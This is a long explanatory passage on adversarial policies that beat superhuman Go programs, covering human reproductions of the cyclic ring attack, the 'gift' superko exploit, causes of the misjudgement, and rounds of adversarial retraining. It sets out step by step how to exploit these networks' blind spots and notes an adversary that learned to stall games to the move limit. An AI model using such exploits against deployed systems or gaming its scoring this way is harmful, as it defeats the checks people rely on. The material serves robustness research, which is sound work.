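Kellin Pelrine, who analysed the adversary's games for the team, learned the attack by studying the game records and then played it without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the Go server KGS. It held the server's highest rank, 9 dan, and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other game he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to *Human games*, a page of the project's website.

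Fifteen games give only a rough estimate of the win rate, between 68% and almost 100%. But an amateur playing ordinary Go against a program this strong would expect to lose every game. Pelrine also gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones and still won. Wang and colleagues point out that a professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or computer.

Pelrine then beat two programs that used 100,000 visits per move. One was KataGo, with a network that Wu had trained for a tournament and that should be at least as strong as the 2022 network. The other was Leela Zero, an older open-source program built on DeepMind's published method. The team published one win against each, which is enough to show that a person can carry out the attack against that much search, but not to estimate how often it works. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games.

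### How a person carries it out

A person follows the adversary's plan by luring the program into forming a ring around a small group, then surrounding and capturing the ring. The positions the team published from four of Pelrine's games show how long this takes.

| Opponent | Inner group set up by move | Ring surrounded by move | Program resigns around move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
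| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005 | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

In the game against KataGo, the ring still had a gap at move 95. Pelrine had arranged the surrounding stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap, which would complete the ring.

Parts of the attack are easier against a program than they would be against a person. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises readers to surround the ring only lightly. The outer stones don't need eyes of their own as long as the ring can't break out. The player should then start filling the ring's liberties, even if they would lose the race by a normal count, because the program will usually play elsewhere instead of defending, and many of its moves need no reply.

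Deciding which ones do need a reply takes skill. Pelrine's encirclement in the nine-stone game had many weak points, and the bot could easily have made the ring safe or captured important stones around it. Leela Zero could also have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups outside it. Earlier in that game, Pelrine had played to close the ring in instead of making a safe move that connected his own stones. A player who takes such risks has to know which weaknesses the program is likely to overlook and make the capture certain before the program's search finds the danger. In the even game against JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, while it still had several liberties.

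The inner group can also be awkward. The bot's nine handicap stones surrounded Pelrine's group from the start.

The player also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine's only loss to JBXKata005 came from failing to do this, and others had the same trouble. One player in the Go server thread described getting a KataGo bot to give up a large group but still losing the game.

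### How strong the player has to be

An amateur in Go is anyone without professional status, which players normally earn through a professional association. Amateurs range from beginners to people who can give some professionals a hard game. Their ranks run from about 30 kyu down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. According to the LessWrong post, the American Go Association's records indicate that Pelrine was about 6 dan when he was an active player, which the post compares to an international master in chess. The Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur ranking, which is also 6 dan if the scale ends at 7 dan. The post's explanation of how to beat the program first warns readers that they probably can't do it themselves.

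Pelrine himself said the method is "not super-difficult" to learn and that an intermediate player could use it, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI*. A game from late 2022 offers some evidence for this. A player in the Go server thread reported beating a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts per move, about half the search the 2022 network needs to surpass the best humans. A participant in RobertJasiek's *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on another Go forum, gives that player's rank as 5 kyu, about ten handicap stones weaker than Pelrine. A 5-kyu player would normally have no chance against such a bot. But one reported win against a bot using so little search does not show that the same player could beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

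The attack is easy to describe, but a beginner could not carry it out, because it requires keeping groups alive, reading captures several moves ahead and estimating the score. The beginner on the team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, but could not beat the KataGo used in the experiments, even with the simpler pass attack.

The adversary program plays Go at novice strength, but it can carry out an attack that a human novice can't. It had played more than a million games against KataGo, according to Slashdot's excerpt, and it uses KataGo's own network to predict the likely reply to each move. Pelrine had neither advantage and made up for it with general skill at Go.

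### The adversary against unfamiliar programs

Wang and colleagues tested whether other programs shared KataGo's weakness by playing the adversary, with no further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF 80,000. At these settings each won most of its games against the 2022 network at 128 visits, so the team considers both superhuman.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF, and the difference between the two programs may be chance. Even these rates are far higher than a novice could achieve. Gleave and colleagues think the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against these programs. A team member calculated on LessWrong that someone who won 3.5% of games against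 the world's top player would rank among the best 250 in the world. The same person confirmed that the adversary won these games by capturing rings.

Still, this is a steep drop from the adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo. The adversary's search always uses KataGo's policy network to predict the opponent's replies, and many of these predictions are wrong against Leela Zero or ELF. Wang and colleagues describe the adversary as "continually surprised" in these games.

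Such errors add up quickly over a long sequence. As a simplified example, suppose a trap works only if the opponent makes 20 expected replies in a row. If KataGo makes each one with a probability of 99.8%, the trap works about 96% of the time (0.998<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.96). If another program makes each one with a probability of 87%, the trap works only about 6% of the time. The real adversary can change its plan after an unexpected reply, but it bases the new plan on the same faulty predictions, and its network has trained only on positions that arise against KataGo.

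The team did not test how much the attack would improve with better predictions, because connecting the other programs to the adversary's search would have taken a lot of extra programming. Wu expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF to beat that program consistently. He added that programs tend to play different moves, which could make a ring easier to set up against some than others.

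A person who understands the attack does not need to predict every reply. Pelrine knew what the finished trap had to look like, so when the program played an unexpected move, he could look for another way to build it. That probably explains why he did much better against Leela Zero than the adversary did. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Leela Zero searched about ten times as much against the adversary as in his nine-game series, but he also beat it at 100,000 visits.

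His approach works only if the other program misjudges rings in the same way. Wu had checked this by giving test positions to Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent program based on DeepMind's method, and all three badly misjudged them. In the discussion that RobertJasiek started, Wu recalled running such tests in about 2020 or 2021, when people first noticed the problem with rings. So Wu, who developed KataGo, knew of the misjudgement before the team trained its adversary. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the misjudgement to win games.

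### Wins by other players

Once the attack was public, other people repeated it against KataGo and tried it on more programs. Wang and colleagues report human wins against ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Sai is another open-source program, and FineArt is a closed-source program owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Gleave and colleagues link to an example game against Sai and one against FineArt.

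The evidence is weaker for Golaxy, a closed-source program from another Chinese company. Tseng and colleagues list it among the programs that the attack works against, but the evidence a team member cited on LessWrong was a video on the Chinese site Bilibili, in which Golaxy and FineArt misjudge positions that already contain a ring. As the team member acknowledged, a program may misjudge such a position without letting an opponent reach it in a real game.

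| Program | Trained adversary's wins | Reported wins by people | Misjudges test positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | Yes, including Pelrine's | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | Yes | Yes |
| FineArt | Not tested | Yes, with an example game | Yes |
| Sai | Not tested | Yes, with an example game | No test reported |
| Golaxy | Not tested | None cited | Yes |
| MiniGo | Not tested | None cited | Yes |

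The person who posted the video also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones. By early 2023, players in the Go server thread had seen others using the strategy on the Fox server and against the bots of AI Sensei, a game-analysis site. In April 2023, *How to Beat Superhuman AIs*, a post on the community site MetaFilter, recommended a video in which Nick Sibicky, a strong amateur, demonstrated the strategy. Most of these reports describe successes without counting failures, so they show that many people could make the attack work but not how often it worked.

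The team's adversary needed to run KataGo's network during training, which outsiders cannot do with a program whose owner keeps it private. Wang and colleagues suggested that an attacker could study an open program and apply what they learned to a closed one. Players did this when they learned the attack from games against KataGo and then used it to beat FineArt.

### Copying the later attacks

By December 2023 KataGo had trained on many positions with rings, and Tseng and colleagues had to train new adversaries to beat it. Pelrine tried to copy three of their attacks against the December 2023 network, again from game records and without computer help, and his success varied greatly from one attack to another.

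The easiest of the three uses a larger, elongated ring. Pelrine won on his third attempt, against a program using 4,096 visits per move. He had to make the inner group big without leaving the program room to invade it or letting the ring connect to the program's other groups. He also gave his outer groups plenty of liberties so the program would struggle to save the ring by capturing one of them.

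Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with a second ring attack, even with KataGo at only 512 visits. The attack depends on a particular arrangement of cutting points, and it often failed even when he reproduced the arrangement carefully. In the game he won, his decisive threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. He suspects that this made KataGo less likely to search the moves that captured the ring. More search would not necessarily have helped, since KataGo made the same mistake in that position at 4,096 visits. The trained adversary does not seem to use such moves, so it may exploit something in the network that Pelrine did not find.

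In the third attack, which involves no ring, the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones unnecessarily in a position where KataGo then needs to recapture one. The superko rule forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Pelrine could do this when KataGo played without search. Inducing the mistake was simple, but he had to keep the game close enough for it to change the result. His attempts against KataGo at 256 and 512 visits all failed.

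Tseng and colleagues think this attack is harder for people because KataGo has to search that part of the board enough to choose the losing move, but not enough to find the disaster a few moves later. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play those instead, but otherwise it will search the local position further and find the problem. The trained adversary seems able to get the right amount of search at 512 visits, though its win rate falls sharply beyond about 1,000. With a ring, the attacker only needs the program to search elsewhere, and can induce the decisive mistake many moves before the capture. Pelrine's easiest win of the series was another ring attack, against a transformer-based program that Tseng's team had trained, even though the program used 65,536 visits per move.

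## Why the programs misjudge encircling groups

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo come from separate teams, yet all four misjudge groups that form a ring, so the cause is probably something they share. Their networks have the same basic design and learned through self-play, and their searches rely on the resulting value networks. David Wu suspects that the networks learn a shortcut for judging groups which fails when a group closes into a ring.

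### Counting along a chain of stones

To judge a group, a network has to count liberties and eyes that may lie far apart. These networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant liberty moves only one point per layer. KataGo also takes averages and maxima over the whole board, which spread information faster but do not show which stones belong together.

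In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along its connected stones, as in a game of telephone. A stone with one liberty of its own that receives a count of three from the east would pass a count of four to the west, while a separate count travels east in the same way. This would give the right total when every branch of the group comes to an end, because each liberty is counted once. In a ring, the counts can keep going round and include the same liberties again.

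The invented position below illustrates the error with a much simpler procedure than a real network would use. The ring has 20 black stones, including those marked S and B, and four liberties, marked a to d. Each O is a white stone, and the two dots are the eyes of the white group inside.

```
O O a O b O c O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X d
O X O O O O O X O
O S X X B X X X O
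O O O O O O O O O
```

Stone S has no liberties of its own. After *t* steps, its total includes the liberties of the *t* nearest stones in each direction:

$$T(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(L_k+L_{-k}\right)$$

*L<sub>k</sub>* is the number of liberties next to the stone *k* places clockwise from S, and *L<sub>−k</sub>* is the number next to the stone *k* places counterclockwise. Because the ring has 20 stones, the stone 25 places away is also the stone five places away, so its liberty is counted again. If a white stone replaces B, the chain has two ends and no liberty is counted twice.

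| Steps | Total at S, chain broken at B | Total at S, closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

The broken chain's liberty total settles at four, which is correct. The ring's total keeps growing, and the 2022 network has enough layers for at least 40 steps. A white group with ten liberties would easily beat this black ring in a race to capture, but a network that counted 16 liberties for the ring would predict a win for Black.

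In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go players' forum, David Wu described the same mistake with eyes. If a ring has one eye and the network counts it twice, the ring appears to have two and to be permanently safe. KataGo's input marks every group with three liberties or fewer, so the network has the correct liberty count in the last moves of the attack. Yet its win estimate often stays above 99% until one move before the capture, which miscounted eyes could explain but miscounted liberties alone would not.

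A programmer would prevent the error by keeping a list of the stones already counted. A network would need extra capacity to do the equivalent, and David Wu thinks training does little to encourage this because the simpler count works in more than 99.9% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, don't cause the error because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such rings are very common in the training games.

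### Breaking the ring

One commenter doubted this explanation because KataGo solves other problems in which a surrounded group takes away liberties from within. David Wu replied that he had edited many misjudged positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself but the inner group stayed surrounded, and the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group. He described the pattern as consistent but gave no figures.

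These edits are good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, rather than the inner group or the general difficulty of capturing races. They do not show what the network computes, because any method that works on open chains and fails on closed ones would give the same result. David Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation but had no direct confirmation of the counting procedure.

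Wang and colleagues looked for the difference inside the 2022 network by comparing its activations, the values that its layers compute, on two positions. One position contained a ring, and the other differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. Each layer has many channels, and each channel holds one value for every point on the board. The activations were still fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26.

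The team also gave the position with the ring to a later KataGo network that had trained on such positions. Its activations differed from the 2022 network's in a similar way, again mainly in a few channels at layer 26. Breaking the ring and training on rings therefore seem to affect the same small part of the computation.

The location is consistent with David Wu's account, because by layer 26 information moving from neighbour to neighbour has had time to go all the way round many rings. But other ways of recognising a large shape would also need many layers. The comparison identifies channels that respond to the ring, but it doesn't show that they count liberties or eyes, or that they cause the mistake. A stronger test would change the values in those channels and check whether KataGo's evaluation of the ring changed.

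Before David Wu proposed his explanation, a group of interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal values, had also looked at the related problem of liberty counting in Leela Zero. One researcher wrote in the LessWrong discussion that the group had not got very far, but expected a rough explanation of the cyclic attack to be fairly easy to find.

### Replacing the convolutions

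If the trouble comes from passing information between neighbours, a transformer might avoid it, because it can connect distant points directly. David Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go, but Tseng and colleagues later built one.

Their program uses a 16-layer vision transformer, a design from image recognition, and divides the board into squares of two by two points. The team kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and general training method. The network trained from scratch on only its own games, so it could not have learned the error by imitating a convolutional program.

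Training took the equivalent of 563 days on a single V100 GPU. The team estimates the program's Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. At the higher setting, it beat the professional Yilun Yang by 12 points, according to *Vision transformer*, a page of the project's website. It lost to Ryan Li in the Flying Dagger opening, then won a rematch by four points after Li agreed to avoid that opening.

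Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The team then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 V100 GPU-days. The retrained adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, still by capturing rings.

The new attack looks somewhat different, with small inner groups and crowded boards. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the research, one commenter wondered whether the original attack had therefore been partly a problem with convolutional networks. David Wu replied that an adversary has little incentive to explore further once it finds one kind of ring that works, so the kind it settles on means little. The team's results support him, since the adversary trained against the transformer also beat a small convolutional network trained for comparison. It was therefore not relying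 on a weakness peculiar to transformers.

The adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer it attacked, counting its earlier training against KataGo. The result is therefore little evidence of how much computation an attack on a transformer would take from a random start. It is much better evidence about whether convolutions cause the misjudgment, because the transformer is a strong program without them and it made the same kind of mistake.

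Sixteen layers may be too few for the reasoning that a large ring requires. If so, the transformer should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But the adversary regularly beat it on 13 by 13 boards, and the team constructed a ring on an 11 by 11 board that the transformer misjudged with 512 visits. The team thinks a slightly deeper transformer is unlikely to help, but does not rule out that a much deeper one or a different design would.

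The experiment shows that a network can make this error without convolutions. Convolutions may still make the error more likely, and convolutional networks may still count in the way David Wu described. A transformer could learn a different shortcut that also works on ordinary groups and fails on rings. In the team's training runs, the convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests a small advantage for the transformer.

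Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a larger difference in *ResTNet*, which combined the two designs. The team, which does not include David Wu, trained two networks of ten blocks each on a million games between strong human amateurs. One network was entirely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks. Both used search to play against the cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, with 30 games from each position. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid.

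The researchers also had each network predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. Always predicting 0 would give a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, so it often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence. The hybrid's error was 1.07, which is far lower but still no better than always predicting 0.

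The hybrid seems better at combining information from across the board. A 2025 revision of the paper describes a test with ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and a distant stone can decide whether it escapes. The researchers froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict the result from the network's internal values. The predictions were right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid. The researchers also mapped which points the hybrid's transformer blocks drew on. One map highlighted white stones all over the board that would survive to the end. The maps don't show what the network does with the information from those points.

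The difference between 70% and 24% may overstate the hybrid's resistance to the attack, because the adversary had not trained against either network. The pure transformer also lost only a few games to the original adversary, but it lost most of its games once the adversary had trained against it.

### Positions that training rarely produces

A shortcut can survive in training only if the games rarely expose it. David Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years.

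Even some games with ring-shaped groups do not correct a network's tendency to overestimate the strength of rings. Go players call a ring a "two-headed dragon" when it lives with two eyes that would normally be useless because the opponent could force the player to fill them in. The ring connects the stones around each eye to the other eye, so the opponent cannot attack either one separately. A network that overestimates rings judges this group correctly, but for the wrong reason.

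Self-play can also reinforce the mistake. Both players use the same value network, so if it rates Black's ring as safe, neither player has a reason to defend or attack it. The ring usually survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the rating. To expose the error, White would have to surround the ring and fill its liberties with a long series of moves that the network rates as pointless. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause because a program that only plays an identical opponent may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings.

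Programs can make this error without learning from self-play. A convolutional network that Wu and colleagues trained entirely on human games also misjudged encircling groups badly. These groups are rare in both human and self-play games, so the shortage of examples is a more likely cause than self-play itself. Self-play makes the shortage harder to overcome because the program produces its own examples.

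The few rings that do occur also differ from one another. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, David Wu listed some of the features that matter, such as:

- the size of the ring and of any eye it contains
- whether its stones are solidly or loosely connected
- whether the inner group is alive, dead or unsettled
- how many liberties each group has, and whether any of them depend on a ko

An encircling group that varied in only six features, with three possibilities for each, could take 729 forms. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn from. David Wu thinks too little of this learning carries over to encircling groups.

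The best evidence that examples matter comes from KataGo's own training. According to David Wu, the network's judgement of many positions with rings changed dramatically within two months after the project began using such positions to start a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games, even though the network's basic design and the training method stayed the same. Some kinds of ring were harder to learn than others, as one would expect if the network has to learn many of them separately.

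The attack in which KataGo gives away two stones involves no ring but seems to have a similar cause. David Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, which forbids KataGo's recapture. The choice of rule almost never matters, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order. His best guess is that the network treats the dangerous case like the harmless ones.

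The rarity of large rings cannot fully explain the programs' errors, because people seldom meet them either. An amateur who has never seen one can still count its liberties correctly, since the rule is the same for every group. The network must have learned something narrower than the rule. Convolutional networks may have learned to pass a liberty count from stone to stone, but nobody has established what the transformer learned.

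### Search that repeats the mistake

The 2022 network also loses to the adversary without search, so the error does not start in the search. But search often fails to correct the error because it relies on the same networks for both White's and Black's moves, so it rarely follows White's plan as far as the capture.

Even when a few playouts reach the capture, they have little effect at first. Suppose that KataGo has made 1,000 playouts after a move that loses the ring. In 990 of them the network still gives Black a 99% chance of winning, and in the other ten, which reach the capture, it gives Black 1%. The average is

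$$\frac{990\times0.99+10\times0.01}{1000}\approx0.98$$

The losing move still looks excellent until the search finds White's capture. The search then sends more playouts down that line, and the move's average falls quickly. This helps explain why KataGo's win estimate can stay high for so long and then collapse within a move or two.

Wang and colleagues point out that a program with unlimited search would never make a mistake, whatever its network's flaws. But KataGo's training games use at most a few thousand visits per move, and in Pelrine's ten test positions, a search of 5,000 visits found the right move in only two. The policy network learns from such limited searches, so when a ring does appear in training, the search will often choose the losing move that the policy network already rates highest.

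## Attempts to repair KataGo

If the programs misjudge rings because rings are rare in their training games, adding more of them should improve KataGo. In December 2022 David Wu wrote a set of positions modelled on the original adversary's games and started some of KataGo's self-play games from them. Tseng and colleagues report that these were 0.08% of the games at first. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players reported other arrangements that fooled the program. The developers had used the same method to correct KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger opening. In total, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from special positions.

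Such a position makes the two copies play out a fight they would rarely reach on their own. But the adversary takes no part in these games. Both copies play as KataGo normally does from there, so the network learns only from continuations its own search finds.

### The first repair and the first new attack

The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million further training steps. By May 2023 the repair seemed to have worked. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page of the project's website, the network released that month beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search, whereas the 2022 network had lost every such game.

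The researchers then continued training the adversary, this time against the May 2023 network. After another 168 million steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against that network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won seven of 40, which puts the true win rate between 7% and 33%. It still captured rings, but built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

The repair roughly halved the attack's success rate at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had won 97% of games against the 2022 network. The extra training took about 1,155 GPU-days, measured on V100 processors. The May 2023 network had taken about 25,900 GPU-days to train.

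### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next used two adversaries to attack the December 2023 network, which had a newer design with 18 blocks and 3.3 times as much training on rings as the May 2023 network. They started one adversary from an early version of the original that could beat the 2022 network without search but had not yet settled on rings. As they had hoped, this left room for a different kind of attack.

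The invented position below shows how the new attack works. The bottom row is the edge of the board. X marks the stones of Black, the adversary, O and W mark those of White, KataGo, and a and b are empty points. The white stones around the black group belong to living groups.

```
O O O O O O O O
O O . O . O O O
O X X X X X O O
O X . X a W b O
```

Black's group has one eye in the bottom row and needs a second. If Black plays at a, threatening to capture W, White connects at b and the group still has only one eye. The group is therefore dead, and White can leave it alone. KataGo instead plays at a:

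1. White's stones at a and W now form a pair with a single liberty, at b.
2. Black plays at b and captures both stones.
3. Black's new stone has only one liberty, the point where W stood. White wants to play there and capture it. But that would leave a white stone at W and nothing at a or b, which is exactly the position before White's gift, and the superko rule forbids it.
4. White has to play somewhere else. Black plays where W stood, which turns a into a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

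Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". White can escape by making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, which changes the board and so allows White to retake. The attacker therefore has to leave few such threats on the board. Even when White can retake, the sacrifice gains nothing, because the position is the same as before and it is Black's turn, as if White had passed.

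Tseng and colleagues found the mistake strange because KataGo trained under superko rules and its network's input marks every point that superko forbids. In the position above, though, the mark would appear only at step 3, and the network has to recognise the danger two moves earlier to avoid the gift. A person would connect at b or ignore the group.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, describes a game that shows the whole attack. KataGo plays White with 512 visits, and its estimate of its winning chances reaches 98% by move 24. At move 206 it gives away two stones without harm, and it does the same several more times on two parts of the board. After Black makes an eye at the top at move 263, giving away two more stones there would save Black's group. KataGo does this at move 344, and three moves later the group has two eyes. White still appears to be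 ahead until it repeats the mistake on the left side at move 366. Black wins by 10.5 points. KataGo's earlier, harmless losses of two stones fit David Wu's guess that the network doesn't distinguish them from the dangerous one.

The gift adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the number that network needs to surpass the best humans. During training, the adversary learned to prolong ko fights until games reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. The researchers feared it would learn to stall in positions it would otherwise lose, so they counted games that reached the limit as losses. This cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty greater than that for the heaviest possible ordinary defeat, which ended the stalling.

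This adversary is extremely specialised. It won no games against the 2022 network or the team's transformer, even when they used only four visits. The underlying error is more widespread. David Wu gave older KataGo networks positions from the adversary's games, which they also misjudged, so training on rings probably did not create the weakness. The older networks just didn't play into it against this adversary.

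### Two more rings

The second adversary started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. It trained against KataGo networks released between August and December 2023, moving to newer ones over several months. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The later adversary's inner group had almost the same shape in every game, with a distinctive pair of cuts, whereas the original adversary's groups varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training on rings blocked many versions of the attack but left a narrow one that still worked. In one game at 65,536 visits, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came at move 210, and the adversary captured it at move 217.

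In February 2024 David Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. This repair took effect faster than the first. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

The team then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its attack produces a larger, elongated ring, which it surrounds slowly. In one game, the inner group takes shape by move 63, and the adversary begins to surround the ring in earnest at about move 129. KataGo completes the ring at move 198, which makes its loss certain. The adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped its training to save computing time.

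| KataGo network | Attack | Visits | Adversary's wins | Extra training, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 100,000 | 17.5% | same adversary |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | about 1,700 |
| December 2023 | Ring with a pair of cuts | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Ring with a pair of cuts | 65,536 | 27% | same adversary |
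| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | same adversary |

The last column excludes the training of the earlier adversary that each attack started from. It shows no upward trend in the training needed to attack KataGo, although the comparison is rough. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary with the pair of cuts took longer partly because it trained against a long series of victims and partly because it happened to find a shape that was hard to improve.

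The large ring weakness also existed before the February repair. Its adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary that had trained against that network. The repair covered the shapes in the added positions but not this one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

David Wu's repairs came months apart and made up a tiny part of KataGo's training, since he also had to protect its ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more determined effort would eventually leave no attacks to fix. They set up an arms race in which a defender and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds, starting with the 2022 network against the original cyclic adversary.

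In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. Self-play supplied about 90% of the training data because the defender learned from both sides' moves in those games but only from its own moves against the adversary. The defender used 300 visits and the adversary 600, half of which needed only the adversary's small network. When the defender stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary against it through victim-play until the adversary won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its computing budget.

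In every round, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It seldom reached 100%, even though the adversary otherwise played poorly. In the first round, the researchers kept training long after progress had stopped, hoping for a perfect record, but did not get one. With very little search, the defender still lost often.

The ninth defender could beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds. One reason is that its window of recent training games was large enough to hold games from every round, so it kept practising against old attacks. The researchers had not planned this. The adversaries could generally still beat earlier defenders too, even though their own windows no longer contained games against those defenders.

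All the adversaries captured rings, but they set them up differently. The first put a small living group inside and got the defender to give its ring an eye. The second made the inner group very large. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed an area, then let the defender invade and cut off the stones that became the inner group. The seventh and eighth used inner groups with ko fights in them. The ninth began with two kos, then replaced them with a diamond of four stones. A person who could defend against one of these attacks could almost certainly defend against all of them, but the network had to relearn much of the defence each time.

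That explains how a defender could beat eight adversaries and lose to the ninth. The researchers trained the ninth for longer than most of the others and never let the defender practise against it. This adversary won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more, but the ninth adversary beat those defenders too. The earlier adversaries' failures therefore did not show that the defenders were safer. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining the first idea that partly worked. If so, some of the later rounds gave the defender little useful practice.

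### Attackers who had not taken part

The ninth adversary had an advantage because it had trained against all the earlier defenders. A real attacker would see only the final defender, so the team trained two more adversaries against that one alone.

One of them started from the same early stage as the gift adversary and learned another ring attack, which relies on bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of the points, the player takes the other, so the pairs are effectively connected. The adversary gets the defender to build a large ring that includes several of these joints. It surrounds the ring and leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the defender could capture them at any time.

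In a game from *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of the project's website, the ring is visible by move 102, and the adversary spends more than 100 moves enclosing it. At move 217 the adversary threatens to split the ring at a joint. The defender connects at moves 218 and 220, as anyone normally would, but each connection fills one of the ring's liberties. Another mistake at move 222 lets the adversary capture the ring at move 223. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

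This adversary won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary, which was trained starting from the finished original, won about 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passes on its first few turns, and nobody has established what it gains from this. It may be exploiting the unusual number of stones on the board, or the passes may suit the way it plays elsewhere.

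At 512 visits the adversaries were searching slightly more positions than the defender, so they might have won by looking further ahead. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the adversaries' search. With no search, these two and the gift adversary still won 13% to 29% of games against their victims at 512 visits. With 64 visits they won 55% to 91%, so their success came mainly from the victims' errors.

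Both newcomers failed at 4,096 visits, which is the best result for any of the repairs. Their progress stalled, whereas the original adversary had gone on to beat the 2022 network at much higher levels of search. But a stall is weak evidence that no attack exists, because the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before its win rate suddenly rose. And the ninth adversary, which never trained against more than 512 visits, shows that the final defender has weaknesses even at 65,536.

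The defender gained protection but lost some of its ordinary strength. At 4,096 visits it lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network, a difference of about 107 Elo points, though it remained far stronger than any human. The team's simplified self-play settings may account for part of the drop in strength.

### What the attacks and repairs cost

Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Single rounds of defence took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, and single rounds of attack between 238 and 1,195. Teaching a network to resist a known attack takes much less compute than finding the attack, but a defender who wants to be safe in advance has to do both.

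Tseng and colleagues usually compare the total compute used to train an adversary with the total used to train its victim. The victims' totals include all of KataGo's ordinary training, which the team estimates at about 21,700 GPU-days for the 2022 network. This is higher than the earlier estimate of at least 15,881 GPU-days, mainly because it includes the extra search in the volunteers' training games.

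| Victim | Victim's training, GPU-days | Adversary | Adversary's training, GPU-days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 21,681 | Original | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 network | 25,888 | Ring at the side | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 network | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% |
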